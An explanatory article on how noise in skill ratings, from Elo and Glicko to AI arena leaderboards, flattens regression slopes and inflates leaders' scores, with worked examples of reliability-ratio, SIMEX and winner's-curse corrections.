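# Noisy skill ratings and AI capability gaps: attenuation bias and the SIMEX correction

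## Ratings, rating gaps and the regressions that use them

A skill rating is a number, calculated from the results of past contests, that represents how strong a competitor is relative to others. A rating gap is the difference between two competitors' ratings. Chess has used the physicist Arpad Elo's rating system since the early 1960s. AI models have had ratings since 2023, when a research project at UC Berkeley began asking visitors to its website which of two models had written the better answer.

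Suppose a researcher wants to know whether higher-rated AI models save programmers more time. For each of thirty pairs of models, she measures how many more minutes one model saves than the other on the same tasks. She then regresses that difference on the rating gap, fitting the straight line that best predicts minutes from rating points, and finds that the line is nearly flat. Whatever the ratings measure may matter little to programmers. But the ratings are also estimates from a limited number of votes, and noise in a predictor usually flattens the line even when the true relation is steep, an effect called attenuation bias. Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) is one way to estimate how much of the flatness comes from noise. It adds more noise to the ratings on purpose, measures how the slope changes, and extrapolates back to the slope expected without noise. Whether its estimate is right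 depends on how the ratings were produced and what kind of errors they contain.

### Elo: one result at a time

Elo's system turns a rating gap into an expected score, with a win worth 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AGI-Elo*, borrow it to rate AI models against individual test questions and give the usual formula. With the gap taken as A's rating minus B's,

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)).

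Equal ratings give a 0.5 chance of winning. A gap of 100 points gives the higher-rated side a 0.64 chance, and a gap of 400 gives it 0.91, or odds of ten to one. The formula is simpler in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. Each point of the gap adds ln 10 / 400, about 0.00576, to the log-odds. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding 500 points to everybody's rating would not change them.

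After each game the winner takes points from the loser. The new rating is the old one plus K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a fixed step size. When a player rated 1600 faces one rated 1500, the higher-rated player's expected score is 0.64. With K = 20, if she wins, she gains 20 × 0.36 = 7.2 points and her opponent loses as many, so the gap widens from 100 to 114.4. If she loses, she drops 12.8 points and the gap narrows to 74.4. The gap can therefore differ by 40 points because of luck in a single game, even though neither player's skill has changed.

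*New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) shows that, for games without draws, the arithmetic many sports bodies use as a rule of thumb is also a proper estimation method. If the expected score follows the logistic curve above, each update is a small step towards the ratings that make the observed results most probable. Because the steps never shrink, the ratings keep fluctuating around those values, and with few games they may not reach them. When Szczecinski applied the analysis to six years of FIFA's ranking of men's national football teams, the ratings of the vast majority of teams had not yet converged.

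### Glicko: a rating with its own uncertainty

An Elo rating is a single number with no measure of its uncertainty, whether it is based on five games or five thousand. The statistician Mark Glickman thought this was the system's fundamental weakness. In *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* (2000), he pointed out that Elo ratings keep fluctuating even when the results are enough to estimate a player's skill well, and that on some online chess servers they swung widely within a couple of hours of play.

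His own system, Glicko, gives each player a second number, the rating deviation, which measures how uncertain the rating is. The deviation shrinks as a player's results come in and grows while the player is idle. A high deviation makes a rating move further after each result. In *Glicko-Boost*, a later extension of the system, Glickman works through an invented tournament in which two players of nearly equal rating each score half a point from six games. In the first round of calculation, the player who entered at 2265 with a deviation of 70 falls by 60 points, while the player who entered at 2255 with a deviation of 200 falls by 204.

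The deviation also enters the prediction. Glicko multiplies the gap by a factor that depends on the opponent's deviation RD,

g = 1 / √(1 + 3q²RD²/π²), with q = ln 10 / 400,

before putting it into the expected-score formula. For a deviation of 50 the factor is 0.99, so almost nothing changes. For a deviation of 200 it is 0.84, and a 100-point lead counts as only 84 points. In other words, Glickman built in an allowance for noise that a plain regression on the rating gap leaves out. Szczecinski reaches much the same conclusion for Elo: the scale that serves for ranking is the wrong one for prediction, because the gaps contain estimation error, and adjusting it improves the forecasts substantially.

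### Bradley–Terry: all results at once

Elo and Glicko give more weight to recent results, which suits competitors whose skill changes. A given version of an AI model is supposed to stay the same, so the order of its contests should not matter, and it is natural to fit all the results together, as the Bradley–Terry model does. Bradley–Terry assumes that the log-odds of one competitor beating another equal the difference between their strengths, and it finds the strengths that best fit the results.

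*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure for a site where researchers vote on AI answers to questions about the scientific literature. Each vote becomes one row of a table with a column for every model. The model whose answer appeared first gets +1, the other gets −1, and all the rest get 0. The outcome is 1 if the first model won. A logistic regression (a regression for yes-or-no outcomes) on these rows gives each model a coefficient, which is its strength. The regression can't handle ties directly, so the team enters every vote twice and counts a tie as one win for each side. To see how uncertain the strengths are, they refit the regression on 100 random resamples of the votes and look at how much the results vary.

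### How an AI arena works

SciArena had about 20,000 votes on 47 models by January 2026. It imitates a far larger site, Arena, which was first called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Arena had a claimed five million monthly users when it took its current name in January 2026.

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and gets two answers from models whose names stay hidden until the visitor votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast when the voter already knows the names do not affect the ranking. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that since March 2026 the site has turned a tenth of ordinary one-model chats into contests between two randomly drawn models, and that it has counted those votes since 12 May. The votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat, so Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley–Terry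 regression. The regression also includes variables for an answer's length, headings, lists and bold type, so that a model's score depends less on style.

Since July 2026 Arena has also published scores that come from reward models (AI systems trained to predict people's preferences) rather than directly from votes. Its *Product Changelog* (2026) calls these AutoEvals. Their errors have a different source from those in vote-based ratings, so a researcher who downloads ratings should check which kind they are.

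LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* explains that the site multiplies its coefficients by 400 and adds 1000 to bring them into the range of chess ratings, and describes this as purely cosmetic. The change doesn't affect rankings, but anyone converting gaps into odds also needs to check which logarithm the coefficients use. In base 10, 400 points mean tenfold odds, as in chess. With natural logarithms, they would mean odds of 2.7 to one, and the slope would be 0.0025 per point instead of 0.00576. Somebody who assumed base 10 when the coefficients used natural logarithms would find a slope less than half the expected size and might well blame noise.

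An Arena score comes with a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range built so that in 95 of 100 repetitions it would contain the true value. Dividing the half-width by 1.96 gives the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. These are some rows from a late-2026 snapshot of Arena's main text leaderboard:

| Rank | Developer | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
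| 1 | Google | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Google | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 6 | Anthropic | 1503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 3–11 |
| 265 | Ai2 | 1321 ± 21 | 819 | 225–295 |

The last column follows a rule that Arena introduced in November 2025. A model's worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. The leader's interval goes down to 1516. Only the next two models' intervals reach above that, to 1527 and 1517, so the leader could really be third.

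The amount of noise varies between models. A model with 800 votes has an interval seven times as wide as one with 84,000, and newly added models tend to have few votes. Uneven vote counts may also make the rating method itself less accurate. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports a comparison in which researchers fitted several rating systems to part of the data from two collections of votes and predicted the rest. Glicko gave the most consistent results when some models had many more comparisons than others. Bradley–Terry could be just as accurate, but only when the comparisons were evenly spread across models. LMArena has since described a reweighting step in its ranking code that is meant to treat models with few comparisons fairly.

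### Reading a gap, tracking it, and predicting with it

The simplest thing to do with a gap is to read it off the leaderboard. On 22 November 2026, after 9.2 million votes on 427 models, Arena (2026) had Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 1527 and its sibling Gemini 4 Argon at 1520. On the chess scale seven points mean that Carbon wins 51 per cent of its contests with Argon. The snapshot in the table puts the top two just four points apart, with intervals of ±10 and ±5. If the two errors are unrelated, which is doubtful for scores that come out of one joint fit, the interval for the gap is √(10² + 5²), or about ±11. The lead could easily be zero. Still, noise of this kind has no preferred direction. It makes a gap between two models picked beforehand too large about as often as too small. (Gaps at the very top are an exception, because whichever model leads a noisy table has probably had some luck.)

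Others follow a gap over time, for instance to judge whether one country's AI developers are catching up with another's. The change in the gap is the difference between two noisy readings, so it is noisier than either reading unless their errors largely cancel. The top two models were four points apart in one snapshot and seven in the other, which isn't enough to conclude that Carbon had improved. Changes in the voters, the prompts or the site's methods can also move a gap when the models are the same.

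Researchers like the one with the thirty pairs instead use the gap as an explanatory variable in a regression. The errors then do not average out, however many pairs there are, so this use needs its own correction.

The measured rating, which is the number on the leaderboard, is the true rating plus an error. Szczecinski suggests thinking of the true rating as what the estimate would become if skills stayed fixed and every competitor played every other endlessly. If arena voters favor confident answers, the true rating includes that preference, and endless voting would only measure it more precisely. A noise correction can therefore at best recover the true arena rating, which may not capture capability.

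Suppose the researcher estimates a slope of 0.02 minutes saved per rating point, so a gap of 100 points goes with two minutes saved. The slope's standard error, which is roughly how much the estimate would vary if she repeated the study with new pairs, is 0.005. That makes anything from about 0.01 to 0.03 plausible. Suppose also that the slope would have been 0.03 with true ratings, which is just at the edge of her range. If she then collects four times as many pairs, the standard error halves and the range narrows to between 0.015 and 0.025, which excludes the true value. The extra data make her more certain of the wrong answer because an ordinary standard error doesn't account for errors in the predictor.

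She cannot know the 0.03. Theory supplies the slope in advance in one case, when the outcome is the result of the game itself and the ratings are on the chess scale. A logistic regression on true gaps should then return 0.00576 per point, and a clearly smaller figure suggests that something is wrong with the gaps or the formula. For minutes saved, sales or exam results, theory gives no slope to compare against, so she has to work out the size of the bias from what is known about the noise.

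Attenuation depends on how large the noise is relative to the real differences among the models in the study. The top fifteen models on Arena's board of 22 November lie within 34 points of each other, and several of the leading scores carry intervals of ±5 or more. If a study compares only those models, a good part of the variation in measured gaps may be error. The first 300 or so places on the board span about 250 points, so a study that drew its pairs from that whole range could use ratings with the same errors and have very little attenuation in its slope.

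## How noise shrinks a slope and can widen a gap

The slope here is minutes saved divided by rating points. Noise in the ratings spreads out the measured gaps but doesn't change the minutes, so the slope comes out too small. The same spreading makes near ties look like leads. Correcting for noise therefore means raising the estimated slope and reducing the leading model's estimated lead.

### The attenuation formula

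Call the true rating gap X, the noise U and the measured gap W, so that W = X + U. The outcome Y, the extra minutes one model saves over another, depends on the true gap:

Y = a + bX + e.

Here b is the slope the researcher wants, and e is everything else that affects the minutes. She doesn't have X, so she regresses Y on W. The least-squares slope is Cov(Y, W) / Var(W), the covariance of Y and W (how much they move together) divided by the variance of W (its average squared distance from its mean).

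If the noise has nothing to do with the true gap or with e, it doesn't move with Y at all. The covariance is then b × Var(X), just as it would be with perfect ratings. The variance underneath does change, because the variances of independent quantities add up: Var(W) = Var(X) + Var(U). Dividing one by the other gives

expected slope = true slope × Var(true gap) / (Var(true gap) + Var(noise)).

The fraction is the reliability ratio, the share of the variance in measured gaps that comes from true gaps. It lies between 0 and 1, so this kind of noise pulls the expected slope toward zero but not past it.

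Suppose the true gaps in a set of chess games have a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from their mean) of 140 points, and the noise in the gaps has a standard deviation of 58 points. Noise of that size arises when each player's rating has an independent standard error of 41 points. The reliability ratio is 140² / (140² + 58²), or 19,600 / 22,964, which is 0.854. A true slope of 0.03 would be estimated at about 0.0256. The noise is 41 per cent as large as the true spread but removes only 15 per cent of the slope, because the formula squares both.

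Smaller true gaps are more common than larger ones, so a measured gap of 200 points is more often a smaller true gap that noise has increased than a larger one that noise has reduced. If true gaps and noise both follow bell curves centred on zero, pairs with a measured gap of 200 points have an average true gap of 0.854 × 200, or 171 points. These pairs therefore save 5.1 minutes on average, while pairs with a true gap of 200 points would save 6.

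Noise in the outcome does no such damage. If the researcher's stopwatch is erratic, its errors simply join e, and the slope becomes less precise without becoming smaller on average. Nab, van Smeden and colleagues (2021), in *mecor*, a description of free software for these corrections, set out both cases and add a third. If the outcome has a systematic error, the slope inherits it: programmers who report only 80 per cent of the minutes they save would cut the slope to 80 per cent as well. (Noise that enters the outcome and the predictor together is another matter, and can push the slope either way.)

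The derivation also assumes classical error, which is noise independent of the true gap. With Berkson error, the noise is independent of the measured gap, and a linear slope doesn't shrink.

The size of the attenuation varies widely in practice. Jerzak and Jessee (2026), in *Attenuation Bias with Latent Predictors*, studied 3,059 respondents to a 2024 American election survey that tested political knowledge with four factual questions. They regressed how strongly respondents felt that voting is a duty on how many questions they answered correctly, for every possible subset of the four questions. The average slope rose with the number of questions, as it should if each extra question makes the measure less noisy. With all four questions the slope was 0.42, and their correction raised it to 0.62. Ideology scores for US senators are much less noisy because they rest on hundreds of votes. Scores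 from two separate sessions of the Senate correlate at 0.99, so a regression on them loses less than one per cent of its slope.

Jerzak and Jessee divide by the square root of the reliability ratio because they first rescale the noisy scores to have a standard deviation of 1, which undoes part of the stretching. The same correction applies to any effect of a rating gap reported per standard deviation. In the chess example the factor is √0.854, or 0.924, so the effect per standard deviation shrinks by 8 per cent, while the effect per rating point shrinks by 15 per cent. Correlation coefficients also shrink by a factor of the square root of the ratio. Dividing a correlation or an effect per standard deviation by the full ratio would overcorrect.

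Averaging slopes over random draws of the ratings shrinks the slope further, because each draw adds more noise to scores that were already noisy. A researcher could try to allow for noise this way by drawing each rating from its range of uncertainty, running the regression, repeating this many times and averaging the slopes. Political scientists often do something similar with scores for ideology or democracy. In the voting example, Jerzak and Jessee got a slope of 0.20 with this method, less than half the uncorrected one. SIMEX also adds noise, but then extrapolates back to estimate the slope without any noise.

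### Why logistic regression behaves a little differently

When the outcome is a win or a loss, the usual tool is logistic regression, and attenuation then has a second part. On the chess scale, a gap of 200 points should produce wins 76 per cent of the time. In the earlier group with a measured gap of 200, the true gaps average only 171, which would lower the win rate to 72.8 per cent through the attenuation already described. The second part arises because the true gaps vary around 171, with a standard deviation of about 54 points. The logistic curve flattens as it approaches certainty, so pairs above 171 gain less in win rate than pairs below it lose, and the group's average win rate falls to 72.3 per cent.

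Keogh and White (2014), in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, describe an approximation that includes this second step. In the notation used here it amounts to

expected slope ≈ true slope × reliability ratio / √(1 + 0.35 b²s²),

where s is the standard deviation of the true gaps behind a given measured gap (54 points in the example) and 0.35 is the square of a constant, 0.59, that comes from replacing the logistic curve with a similar one that is easier to average. Glicko's factor g, which discounts a lead over an opponent with an uncertain rating, has the same shape because it does the same averaging.

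The extra term has little effect on the chess numbers. It lowers the overall factor from 0.854 to 0.840, so the slope per point falls from 0.00576 to 0.00484 rather than to the 0.00492 that the linear formula predicts. The effect is much larger in a pool that mixes beginners with masters, all rated on only a few games. If true gaps have a standard deviation of 400 points and the noise has one of 300, the reliability ratio is 0.64, but the logistic slope falls to about half its true size.

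Simulations show the same pattern. *Bayesian correction for covariate measurement error* (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets for each of several effect sizes and reliability ratios, then applied regression calibration, which replaces each noisy value with the best guess of the true one. Keogh and White note that with a single noisy predictor, this is the same as dividing the slope by the reliability ratio. For a moderate effect (0.5 on the log-odds scale), the corrected slope was unbiased even at a reliability ratio of 0.5, where half the variance is noise. For a large effect of 2, it was too small at a ratio of 0.5 and still slightly too small at 0.9. The linear ratio is therefore a fair guide to logistic regression when the effect or the noise is modest.

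### The same noise in a narrower field

The reliability ratio depends on which competitors a study includes, and two examples with invented numbers show how much. Suppose every arena score has a standard error of 5 points and the errors are independent. The noise in the gap between two scores then has a variance of 5² + 5² = 50.

In the first study, the models' true ratings have a standard deviation of 80 points. Gaps between randomly drawn models have a variance of 2 × 80², or 12,800, so the reliability ratio is 12,800 / 12,850, or 0.996. The second study includes only frontier models, whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 7 points. The variance of the true gaps is 2 × 7², or 98, and the ratio falls to 98 / 148, or 0.66. If the true slope is 0.03 minutes per point in both studies, the estimated slope will be about 0.030 in the first and about 0.020 in the second.

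In this example, a rating point is worth no less at the frontier, but someone comparing the two studies could easily conclude that it is worth less there, and might suppose that all the top models are already good enough for the job. Noise can also cause the opposite mistake. Keogh and White point out that classical noise makes a curved relation look straighter, so it can hide a real levelling-off.

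The frontier figure applies when the researcher chose her models for some reason other than their measured scores, such as taking the newest model from each large developer. If she instead takes every model above some leaderboard score, she includes some models that passed the cutoff only because of measurement error and excludes others that missed it for the same reason. Errors in the selected group are then no longer independent of true ratings, and the formula can overstate the attenuation.

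The researcher with the thirty pairs found a slope of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.005. If her reliability ratio is 0.66, dividing the slope by it gives the true value, 0.03. But the standard error also grows, to 0.0076, so the slope is still four standard errors from zero. Keogh and White list lost statistical power as a separate harm of noisy predictors, and dividing by a constant can't restore it.

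She also has to estimate the ratio. She can do this by subtracting the variance of the noise from the variance of the measured ratings, then dividing the result by the variance of the measured ratings. In the frontier illustration, the measured ratings should have a variance of 49 + 25 = 74. But with only fifteen models, a sample variance is typically off by nearly 40 per cent, so she might get 46 or 102. A variance of 46 would give a ratio of 0.46 and a corrected slope of 0.044, while 102 would give 0.75 and 0.026. This range is wide even though she knows the noise variance exactly, and the correction matters most when the field is narrow.

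### How noise leaks into other coefficients

Most regressions have more than one predictor. Suppose the researcher adds the difference between the two models' release dates, in months, because newer models may come with better tools. Noise in the rating gap can bias the coefficient on this difference too, even though she knows the dates exactly.

But newer models tend to have higher ratings. Among pairs with the same measured gap, those where one model is much newer will also tend to have a larger true gap. The regression can't observe the true gap, so it uses the release date as a partial stand-in for it. In symbols, the best linear guess of the true gap from both predictors is, apart from a constant,

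r × measured gap + (1 − r) × k × months,

where k is the average number of true rating points that go with each month. The factor r is a new reliability ratio, which counts only the variation in true gaps that release dates cannot account for. The coefficient on the gap becomes b × r. The coefficient on months becomes its own true value plus b × (1 − r) × k.

With the same spread of 140 points and noise of 58, suppose that the differences in release date have a standard deviation of 10 months and a correlation of 0.7 with the true gaps, so that k is 9.8 points per month. Release dates then account for 49 per cent of the variance in true gaps and leave 9,996 of the original 19,600. The new ratio r is 9,996 / (9,996 + 3,364), or 0.748, so adding an accurate covariate has made the attenuation worse. The coefficient on the gap drops from 0.03 to 0.0224. Even if release dates have no effect of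 their own, their estimated coefficient is 0.074 minutes per month, so a model ten months newer appears to save three quarters of a minute through its age alone. With enough pairs, this spurious effect will be highly significant.

Dividing the gap's coefficient by the simple ratio of 0.854 gives 0.0263, which is still too small, and leaves the false effect of release date unchanged. The right correction adjusts all the coefficients together. In *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error*, Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague (2026) replace the single ratio with a reliability matrix, a table that shows how error in each predictor affects every coefficient, and multiply the estimates by its inverse. This requires knowing how the errors in all the noisy predictors vary together. When there are several noisy predictors, such as gaps from a coding arena and a general one, they find it hard even to describe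 how bias spreads.

Noise in one variable can bias the estimated effect of another in either direction. *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions* gives a rule for when one variable is noisy and the other is exact. The noise exaggerates the estimated effect of the exact variable if the two are positively correlated and affect the outcome in the same direction, or if they are negatively correlated and affect it in opposite directions. In the remaining combinations, the estimate moves toward zero and may go past it.

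Brakenhoff, van Smeden and colleagues (2018), in *Random measurement error*, produced all of these effects using data from real patients, and each result fit the rule. They took records of 7,395 people with vascular disease, treated the original measurements as exact, and added random noise to the risk factor under study, to one of the other variables in the model, or to both, averaging the results over 1,000 repetitions. When they added noise only to diastolic blood pressure (the lower of the two readings), the estimated effect of systolic pressure (the upper one) shrank. The two readings are positively correlated but had opposite relations to heart attacks and strokes once both were in the model. When they added noise only to the ankle-brachial index, a comparison of blood pressure in the leg and the arm, the estimated effect of systolic pressure grew. The index and systolic pressure were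 negatively correlated, and their effects were again opposite. In a third model, the estimated effect of artery-wall thickness barely changed when they added noise to systolic pressure, because systolic pressure had only a weak effect in that model.

The first pattern could arise in a study of AI sales. Suppose that better models cost more, higher ratings raise sales, and higher prices lower them. Rating and price are then positively correlated but have opposite effects on sales, so noise in the ratings makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are.

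Many researchers nevertheless assume that noise can only make their findings too cautious. Brakenhoff and colleagues reviewed 565 medical articles and found that this belief was prevalent, almost always without an analysis to support it. The belief is correct for the slope when a regression has a single noisy predictor with classical error, but not for the coefficients on other predictors when a regression also includes a noisy rating gap.

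### When noise makes gaps too large

Noise affects gaps differently from slopes and can make them look wider. If two models are equally strong and each rating has an independent standard error of 5 points, each model comes out ahead half the time, so the signed gap averages zero. The size of the gap, ignoring which model is ahead, averages 5.6 points.

This inflation shrinks quickly as the true gap grows. A true gap of 10 points appears as 10.5 on average, and for a true gap of 20 the excess is about a hundredth of a point. With squared gaps, noise adds 50 to the average whatever the true gap is. A researcher who wants to know how dispersed a field of models is can therefore average the squared gaps and subtract 50, but no constant correction works for average absolute gaps.

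Choosing the highest score makes the inflation larger. Among ten equally skilled models whose ratings have standard errors of 5 points, the highest rating is on average about 7.7 points too high. It is also, on average, 2.7 points above the second highest and 15.4 above the lowest. With a hundred such models, the highest rating is on average 12.5 points too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often whoever most overestimated the prize's value.

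A benchmark score is an average over a limited set of tasks, so some models do well partly because the tasks happened to suit them. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of the curse, or how much the top score would drop on a fresh set of similar tasks. It covers 14 AI benchmarks from five families, in areas including software engineering, customer service and instruction following.

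Their method treats the published results as the true ones and simulates the effect of chance in which tasks are chosen. From a benchmark with N tasks, they draw a smaller number, m, at random, allowing repeats, and rescore and rerank all the models on this sample. Then they measure how far the sample's top model scores above its own result on the full benchmark. They estimate the inflation by averaging this excess over 5,000 samples and multiplying by √(m/N) to bring it back to the noise level of the full benchmark. For 500 tasks, m is 268. Drawing 500 tasks, as in ordinary resampling, would give too much weight to chance differences among nearly equal models in the published table. Drawing fewer adds noise, which lets those models change places more freely. Because each drawn task includes every model's result, the method also accounts for tasks that are hard for all models.

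SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems. In the snapshot the team used, which had 173 entries, two systems tied for first place with 79.2 per cent. The estimated inflation was 0.9 percentage points, which is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's record in 2025. The two leaders came first in only 30.5 and 29.0 per cent of the resamples, and the third-placed system came first in 26.4 per cent. Thirteen systems met the team's criterion for the leading group.

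Across the 14 benchmarks, the top score was inflated by 0.09 to 3.86 points, and by more than one point on seven of them. The inflation was largest on an instruction-following test with only 50 tasks and 81 models, and smallest on one with 988 prompts. The team estimates that halving the inflation requires about four times as many tasks.

There is good evidence that the correction works on average. Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random 200 times, picked the winner on one half and scored it on the other. The winner's score on the first half was off by an average of 2.38 points, and the correction reduced this to 0.73. These errors are larger than those on the published tables because half a benchmark is noisier than a whole one. In a simulation with known true scores, built to resemble SWE-bench Verified, the correction reduced average inflation from 1.41 to 0.21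 points.

The gain is smaller for any single leaderboard. The typical error in the simulated winner's score, counting errors in both directions, fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points. The method can also overcorrect when there is almost no winner's curse. In an example with two models whose true scores were 50 and 60 per cent, luck inflated the winner's score by only 0.008 points, but the correction subtracted 0.176. The method corrects only for luck in the choice of tasks, so a model trained on the test questions would keep its advantage.

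These figures are percentage points on fixed tests and can't be converted into arena ratings, where each vote compares only two models. But the same mechanism applies wherever people rank noisy scores and look at the top ones.

### Which correction for which question

The reliability ratio can also correct the leader's score, but the researcher multiplies a rating by the ratio, whereas she divides a slope by it. In the frontier illustration, if true ratings and errors both follow bell curves, a model that measures 10 points above its group's average is, as a best guess, truly 6.6 points above it. Dividing by 0.66 would turn the 10 into about 15 and add to the exaggeration. She also should not make both corrections in one analysis. If the model behind them is right, ratings shrunk this way have Berkson error, and a linear slope on them needs no further correction.

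| Quantity wanted | Direction of the bias | Is an attenuation correction the right remedy? |
|---|---|---|
| Slope on a noisy rating gap, the only predictor | Toward zero | Yes |
| The same slope in a logistic regression | Toward zero, slightly more strongly | Yes, but the linear ratio falls short when effects and noise are large |
| Coefficient of an exact covariate that correlates with the gap | Either way | Only one that corrects all the coefficients together |
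| Gap between two models chosen beforehand | None on average | No |
| Size of a gap, whichever model is ahead | Too large, mainly for near ties | No; for squared gaps, subtract the noise variance |
| Score of the apparent leader | Too high | No; pull the score down |

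## Finding out what kind of noise the ratings carry, and how much

Correcting for attenuation requires an estimate of the noise variance. That estimate is only useful if the noise is the kind that flattens slopes. Some ratings mostly carry another kind, which needs almost no correction, so the researcher should determine the kind of noise before estimating its variance.

### Classical and Berkson error

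With classical error, the kind assumed so far, repeated measurements vary around the true value. *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment* traces this error to imprecise instruments. With Berkson error, the true value varies around the measurement: X = W + U, where the error U is unrelated to the measured gap W. Epidemiologists encounter it when they can't measure people individually. In *Adjusting for Berkson error in exposure in ordinary and conditional logistic regression*, Oraby, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) used a table of typical electromagnetic field exposures for each occupation. Every welder, for example, is assigned the average for welders, and individual welders' true exposures vary around it.

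Berkson error makes measured values less spread out than true ones, since a table of averages leaves out the differences among welders.

To see why a linear slope survives Berkson error, put W + U in place of X in the regression equation:

Y = a + bX + e = a + bW + (bU + e).

The term bU is unrelated to W, so it acts like extra noise in the outcome. The estimated slope becomes less precise, but on average it still equals b.

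Arslan (2026), in *Berkson Error*, simulated both classical and Berkson error 1,000 times, with 3,000 observations each and a true slope of 0.8. With classical error, the average estimated slope was 0.54, and the 95 per cent confidence interval never contained the true value. With Berkson error, the average was 0.80, and the interval contained the true value 96 per cent of the time.

### Which ratings carry which kind

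A maximum-likelihood Bradley–Terry fit chooses the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. It uses no prior assumption about how strong models usually are, so nothing reduces the effect of lucky votes on a model's score. This makes the error roughly classical. It is not exactly classical because the fit exaggerates strengths when votes are few (a model that won every vote would get an infinite score), and because some regression software pulls large coefficients toward zero by default.

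A Bayesian system starts from a prior, a distribution of plausible strengths before any results come in, and updates it with each result. The average of the updated distribution is the posterior mean. If the prior matches the real distribution of skill, players with a posterior mean of 1700 have true ratings that average 1700, so the error is Berkson. Glicko ratings are approximately posterior means. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (Glickman, 2025) describes both Glicko and Glicko-2 as approximations to a Bayesian model in which skill drifts over time.

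Real ratings can contain both classical and Berkson error. *Quantifying the short-term effects of air pollution on health*, a simulation study, split the error in its measure of fine particles into 43 per cent classical and 57 per cent Berkson, based on earlier data. No comparable split seems to exist for arena scores.

How a study picks its pairs matters as much as the rating system. Suppose the true ratings on a chess site have a standard deviation of 350 points and each measured rating has a standard error of 50. The best guess of a player's true rating is then 2 per cent closer to the site's average than the measured rating is. The site pairs players with similar ratings, so the measured gaps in its games have a standard deviation of only 140. If the pairing depends only on the measured ratings, a measured gap of 100 points still goes with an average true gap of 98, so the slope should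 be raised by 2 per cent. Someone who treated the noise as classical would subtract 2 × 50² = 5,000 from 140² = 19,600, get a reliability ratio of 0.74, and raise the slope by a third.

Glicko ratings can also have mostly classical error within a narrow group of players. An example is a group of professionals on the same site, chosen for their titles, whose true ratings have a standard deviation of only 70 points. The best estimate of each player's true rating would be about a third of the way from the measured rating to the group's average. Glicko uses a prior meant for the whole site, so it moves each rating only about 2 per cent of the way toward the site's average.

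If the researcher has results that did not go into the published ratings, she can use them to check the kind and amount of noise. She fits a new Bradley–Terry model to those results and regresses the new gaps on the published gaps for the pairs in her study. Noise in the new gaps does not bias the slope, because they are the outcome. A slope near 1 suggests Berkson error, while a slope clearly below 1 suggests classical error and estimates the reliability ratio. A slope above 1 means that the published gaps are too small. The check works best when the new results are plentiful and come from the same period as the published ratings, since changes in skill also lower the slope.

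### When posterior means are not enough

With one predictor and equally precise ratings, the researcher can turn her classical ratings into posterior means and regress on those without a separate correction. This gives the same slope as dividing the uncorrected slope by the reliability ratio.

Arena scores are not equally precise, and this can bias regressions that use them, even after shrinkage. Economists often estimate how good each teacher is, pull the noisier estimates harder toward the average, and use the results to predict student outcomes. *Empirical Bayes shrinkage (mostly) does not correct the measurement error in regression* (Chen, Gu and Kwon, 2026) shows that the slope is right only if a teacher's standard error doesn't help predict the outcome once the teacher's true quality is known. On an arena, new models have few votes and large standard errors. If they also save more time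 because they come with better tools, the condition fails. In the paper's simulations, calibrated to real data, the bias could be severe.

They recommend correcting the slope on the raw scores instead:

corrected slope = Cov(Y, W) / (Var(W) − average noise variance).

This is the reliability correction again, with the average taken over competitors whose noise differs. It requires the noise in W, though not the standard errors, to be unrelated to the outcome, so the ratings and the outcome should come from different data. A chess study should use ratings from before the game, because a rating updated afterwards includes the luck in the result it is supposed to predict.

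When a regression has two noisy predictors, correcting each one separately can leave the slopes biased. Arslan simulated two predictors with a correlation of 0.5 and true slopes of 0.6 and 0.4. When he predicted each true value from its own noisy measure, the slopes were 0.67 and 0.53. When he predicted each from both measures, they were 0.60 and 0.40. A researcher who uses gaps from a coding arena and a general arena would therefore have to estimate each true gap from both measured gaps.

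### How much Berkson error flattens a logistic slope

Oraby and colleagues point out that Berkson error can bias nonlinear models, which include logistic regression. For ratings the bias is usually small, and Glicko's factor g gives its size.

The Bradley–Terry model is equivalent to adding a random amount to the true rating gap in every game and giving the win to whoever is then ahead. The random amount follows a logistic distribution with variance π²/3 in log-odds. One point on the chess scale is worth q = ln 10 / 400 of log-odds, so the variance in rating points is π²/(3q²), a standard deviation of about 315 points.

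If the true gap is itself uncertain and varies independently around the measured gap with variance RD², the total variance is π²/(3q²) + RD². The sum of a logistic and a normal variable has no simple formula, so in *Parameter Estimation in Large Dynamic Paired Comparison Experiments* (1999), Glickman replaced the logistic curve with a normal one of the same variance. The sum is then normal too, and he could convert the result back to a logistic curve at the end. The total standard deviation is √(1 + 3q²RD²/π²) times the original 315 points. A given lead counts for less by the same factor, and g is the reciprocal of that factor.

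When both players' ratings are uncertain, RD² is the sum of their squared deviations. For two players with deviations of 50, RD² is 5,000, the total spread is 323 points, and g is 315/323, or 0.976. A logistic slope on posterior means would fall only slightly, from 0.00576 to about 0.00562 per point. The effect is larger for two newcomers with deviations of 200, for whom g is 0.74.

The constant depends on how one matches the two curves. Glickman uses 3/π², or about 0.30. Szczecinski matches the curves' slopes at the centre, which gives 0.39. In the example of two players with deviations of 50, this lowers the factor only to 0.969.

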